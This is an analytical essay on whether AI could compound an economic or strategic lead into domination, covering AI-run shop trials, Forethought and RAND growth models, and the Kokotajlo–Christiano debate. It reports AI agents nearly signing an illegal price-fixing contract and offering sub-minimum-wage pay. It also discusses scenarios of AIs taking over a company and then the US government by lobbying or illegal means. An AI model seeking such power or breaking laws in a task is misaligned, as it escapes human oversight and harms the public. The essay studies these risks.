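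Leaders who want restraint may not be able to impose it on whoever actually has the advantage. The East India Company's directors in London mostly wanted trade and dividends, and often told their officials not to start expensive wars. Parliament's act of 1784 called schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". Richard Wellesley, who governed the Company's territories from 1798 to 1805, conquered a lot of land anyway. Letters took about six months to arrive, so London usually learned of a war after it had begun. When London replaced him, it kept the land he had taken. The owners of a very capable AI could face the same problem over minutes instead of months. They might sincerely intend to stop short of domination but learn too late what the AI had done for them, or be tempted to keep the gains.

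## Evidence and models of AI compounding its own advantage

Since 2025, researchers have directly tested whether an AI can turn its abilities into wealth by giving AI agents money and a business to run. Most of these businesses have lost money. Other researchers have modeled what would happen if an advantage in AI compounded, and in some of their models one country or company ends up producing most of the world's output.

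### Shops run by AI agents

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, began with a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages an imaginary vending machine. According to IntuitionLabs, the best models made thousands of dollars on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the same task. In some runs, though, the model's performance broke down as the record of past events grew longer. The simulated customers never haggled or lied.

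Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop with real customers in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator and some baskets, and the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month. The model chose the products and prices, and Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to just under $800.

The agent's steepest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee jokingly asked for one, others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

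Anthropic described a second phase in another post called *Project Vend* (December 2025), with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 running the business. By the end, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and the business had grown to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. But the newer models weren't the only cause of the improvement, because Anthropic had changed several things at once. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

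Adding an AI manager helped much less. Anthropic put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of the first. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which is consistent with the earlier formula for correlated errors. In one message, the manager reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by $64.

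The agents also nearly broke the law. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, a type of deal Congress banned in 1958, and the shopkeeper offered an employee a security job below California's minimum wage. People stopped both plans. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the shop in their newsroom, they talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

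By April 2026 Andon Labs had opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco with a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease, run by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent hired the staff, chose the products and ordered too many candles, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in September a local news site found the shop empty of customers and losing money fast.

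An agent based on Google's Gemini opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about four weeks it had made $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of the budget. Part of the money went on setup, and the agent did this well, arranging electricity, internet, permits and wholesale accounts. But it also bought 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. It ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove, according to Andon Labs, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot earlier orders because the model can consider only a limited amount of text at once.

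In the latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, some of the strongest public models invented their own businesses and competed to make the most profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money, so an agent that spent nothing would have won. Eight of the businesses that Andon Labs lists made 11 sales and lost $1,142 in total, including $503 at a service for same-day funeral programs. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

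| Trial | Model | Starting money | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About $1,000 | About a month | Lost about $200 |
| Office shops, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Not published | Several months | Mostly profitable weeks by the end |
| San Francisco shop | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | About five months by September 2026 | Losing money |
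| Stockholm café | Gemini | $21,000 | About four weeks | Over $16,000 of the budget gone |
| Fifteen new businesses | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | $1,000 each | 77 hours | All lost money |

### Why the businesses lost money

Most of the early failures came from a lack of skill. The agents lost track of what they had ordered, guessed at costs and accepted what customers told them. Better tools and procedures fixed many of these faults within months. One of Andon Labs' founders thought that the San Francisco agent could do each task but might lack a sense of strategy, which is harder to fix with a checklist.

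The difficulty of finding customers and the rules explain more of the December result. An unknown business usually sells little in its first three days, whoever runs it. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, required delivery within 24 hours and excluded anything people could get by asking a chatbot. GPT-6.2 Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which presumably closed off some ways of selling.

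Five businesses running for 77 hours each add up to 16 days of trading. By the 3/N rule, no sales in 16 days suggests that each business was attracting at most about one sale every five days. That is a poor start, but not unusual for a small business. The trial didn't include people starting businesses under the same rules, so we can't tell whether the models did worse than humans would have.

None of these trials tested compounding. Only the second phase of Project Vend made steady profits, and it sold to a few offices where people did the physical work. The losses resemble those of the AI traders in Alpha Arena. But similar models earn their makers billions of dollars when people use them for programming. So an AI would be more likely to start compounding through software or AI research, where its edge is largest, than through shopkeeping.

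### Could one country outgrow the rest?

An actor whose resources compound still has to grow faster than its rivals to dominate them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leading country in AI could dominate the others through economic growth alone. It considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, and with robots for physical labor. A country could then spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, although Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

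The essay illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. This is the solution of dY/dt = kY², which is the growth equation dx/dt = a·x^b with b = 2. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its size, so the largest country pulls away from the others. If a leader with 60% of world output and a single rival with 40% both grow this way, the leader has 86% by the time it has grown tenfold.

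The result depends heavily on b. Countries have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, which corresponds to b = 1, and at that value the leader's share would stay at 60%. At b = 0.85, the value Zhang and colleagues measured for public companies, it would fall to 57%.

Trade makes outgrowing the world harder, because countries that trade with one another grow like a single large economy. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, while it and its allies together have more than half. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70%, based on an eightfold increase in Britain's share during the Industrial Revolution. The eightfold increase has to apply to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, because eight times a quarter would be 200%. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the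 United States 73% of the total.

No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought suggests that ending trade might cut output everywhere by two-thirds, which would leave the leader with the same share of total output as before and free to outgrow the others. But the leader may depend more on imports than its rivals do. If its output fell by two-thirds and theirs by only half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become a tie at 20 each.

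Forethought's most convincing objection is that followers can steal or imitate technology that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did when they caught up in the twentieth century. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, helped others build similar systems. The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. For example, American AI firms would compete to advise German factories on building robots in Germany.

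The essay has no equation for copying, but it is easy to add one. Let L be the leader's output, F the follower's, and c the weight of copying in the follower's growth. The follower then grows at the rate

k·((1 − c)·F + c·L)

A leader that starts with 60% of world output needs 4/(1 − c) doublings to reach 90%, where c is the weight of copying. That is four doublings without copying, eight if the weight is one half, and 40 if it is nine-tenths. Forty doublings is growth of about a trillionfold. With that much copying, a country can stay well ahead of the others for a long time but can't pull away from them.

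Blocking this much copying would take a large, coordinated effort, and the government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Forethought thinks an American-led bloc might do it to outgrow authoritarian countries, building on existing chip export controls. A small group might also do it after seizing power in a coup. A leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. That would increase its share of output only if it could claim a larger share of those resources than it already has of output, and Forethought leaves open whether it could.

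### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Forethought applies the argument to a single company and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's computing power before others caught up. That would give it nearly all of the world's intellectual labor, but it would still need factories, machines and robots to use that labor.

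The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for the company to buy. Forethought therefore supposes that the company gets $1 trillion of equipment that can build more of itself, and keeps its monopoly for nine months. If the equipment doubles every month, it would be worth $512 trillion by the end, more than the rest of the world has.

A monthly doubling is much faster than anything in the historical record. Forethought itself estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. At that pace, the company would end up with only $1.7 trillion. At seven months, the shortest doubling time of American aircraft production during the Second World War, it would have $2.4 trillion. Even at 3.3 months, the record pace of Anthropic's revenue, it would have $6.6 trillion, or less than 2% of the world's capital. In a later note, Forethought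 says faster doublings now seem more plausible because the AI involved would be much more capable than the first AGI.

A company's one advantage over a country is that copying is less of a problem, because it can coordinate better internally and refuse trades that would help its rivals. But it starts much smaller, and it has to keep its monopoly while a government with armed forces and courts watches it build industrial strength. The calculation assumes that the government leaves the company alone for nine months, but in June 2026 the American government got Anthropic's two strongest models switched off in less than five hours.

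### The RAND model

Forethought mostly compares countries by total output. RAND's model separates the sources of a lead, which makes it easier to see what would make one last. It compares a leader and a follower, each a country or group of countries, and tracks the gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Some versions also track the gap in other capital.

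Let x be the leader's advantage in quality and z its advantage in use, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the gaps change at the rates

dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

A negative λ means that a gap shrinks by itself, through copying in the case of quality and through the spread of AI to the follower's economy in the case of use. The other two numbers measure how the gaps reinforce each other. With a high β, wide use teaches the leader how to improve its AI, and with a high ρ, better AI leads to wider use. The lead grows if λ₁ + λ₂ is positive or if

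βρ > λ₁λ₂

Suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year if left alone, so both λs are −0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.1, then βρ is 0.01, which is less than the product of the λs, 0.04, and the lead fades with a half-life of about seven years. If they are both 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the lead doubles about once a year. Because the lead is measured on a logarithmic scale, the first doubling turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one, and the second turns that into a sixteenfold one.

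Hardware shortages slow the leader down, since it can't use more AI than its machines can run. They can also protect its lead, because a richer leader can invest more in hardware, run more AI, learn more from using it and get richer still, while the follower can't afford to keep up.

RAND ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, because nobody knows the right ones. The head start lasted between three months and two years. In about 20% of runs, the lead faded. In 2,024 runs, or 51%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made gaps this large more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

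The 51% depends mainly on an assumption about self-improving AI. RAND chose λ₁ at random between −0.3 and 0.5, where a positive value means better AI directly speeds up its owner's further progress. About five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500, therefore assumed self-improving AI, and they produced 1,942 of the hundredfold gaps. In the other 1,500 or so, technological leads fade by themselves, as they generally have in the past. Only 82 of those runs produced a hundredfold gap, so with that historical limit the frequency falls from 51% to about 5%. RAND presents its results as patterns, not forecasts, so neither figure is the probability of a real outcome.

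Countermeasures worked much less well against leads that involved self-improvement. RAND tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength package of measures to restrict the leader's chips, supplies and infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 6% of those with it. Restricting where the leader could sell and use its AI prevented that gap in only 15% and 1% of cases, respectively. Acting earlier generally worked better.

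The main version of the model assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that people can deploy it reliably, so it leaves out the shortage of trusted managers and the slow tasks that AI can't yet do. RAND also analyzes a version in which AI only partly replaces people, and finds that a lasting lead is still possible, though its timing and form would probably change.

### Gradual progress and a decisive lead

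*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if AI improves gradually. People who expect gradual improvement often assume this couldn't happen because others would always be close behind. Kokotajlo accepted Paul Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project would gain a decisive lead at over 30%.

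One writer reasoned that during the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could sometimes have conquered the world. Germany in 1939, for example, might have defeated the whole world of 1910. By his reasoning, if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. A reader objected that the German army would soon have run out of fuel in 1910, because the industries that supplied it didn't exist yet. An AI project years ahead of its suppliers could have a similar problem.

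Kokotajlo then explained how a project could build up such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use public discoveries, so the project that keeps the most discoveries to itself has the most knowledge in total. He expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research, since they depend on people. Even with spies in the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He also thought investors would support a project for several years without profits, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind.

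Christiano replied that a project that keeps its technology to itself falls behind, because its competitors sell theirs and can spend the money on more research and computing. Its backers would also become relatively poorer. If the AI economy doubled every year while a project's funding stayed the same, the project would go from matching its rivals to having an eighth of their resources in three years. The researcher Wei Dai suggested that a project could avoid this by selling AI services without revealing how they work, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo agreed that companies would do this where they could. Christiano argued that a project with much more productive technology could take over the world just by selling its products. Kokotajlo doubted it, because such a company would eventually attract so much attention that others would tax, nationalize or copy it.

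Events since 2019 mostly support Christiano on money. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling any product, so secretive projects can find backers. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, has raised about $220 billion, more than 70 times as much. It has received far more from investors than from customers, but investors paid so much largely because its sales were growing so fast.

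Kokotajlo later described a different mistake in his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose a project is 300 discoveries ahead and its rivals make 100 a year, which gives it a three-year lead. If progress becomes ten times faster, its rivals can make those 300 discoveries in less than four months. Kokotajlo's argument requires the project to stay three years ahead at the faster speed, which would take 3,000 secret discoveries. If the project made only a tenth of new discoveries, or 100 a year, it would need 27 years to add the missing 2,700, even if its rivals kept no secrets.

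A reader asked whether power might depend on the number of discoveries rather than the time needed to catch up, and Kokotajlo allowed that it might. If so, secrecy would help more, because the leader would keep accumulating secrets even as its lead in time shrank. The answer probably depends on whether the leader can use its secrets before others make the same discoveries. A secret method of breaking into computers could be decisive within days, but a better robot design is worth little until somebody has built a factory to make it.

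Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less than it first appeared. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined AIs taking over a company, which would then take over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps illegal methods rather than by fighting it. He also thought that one company doing 30% of the important research at the start might be enough. Federal spending is around $7 trillion a year, roughly 100 times Anthropic's annualized revenue, so control of the government would be worth between six and seven doublings at once.
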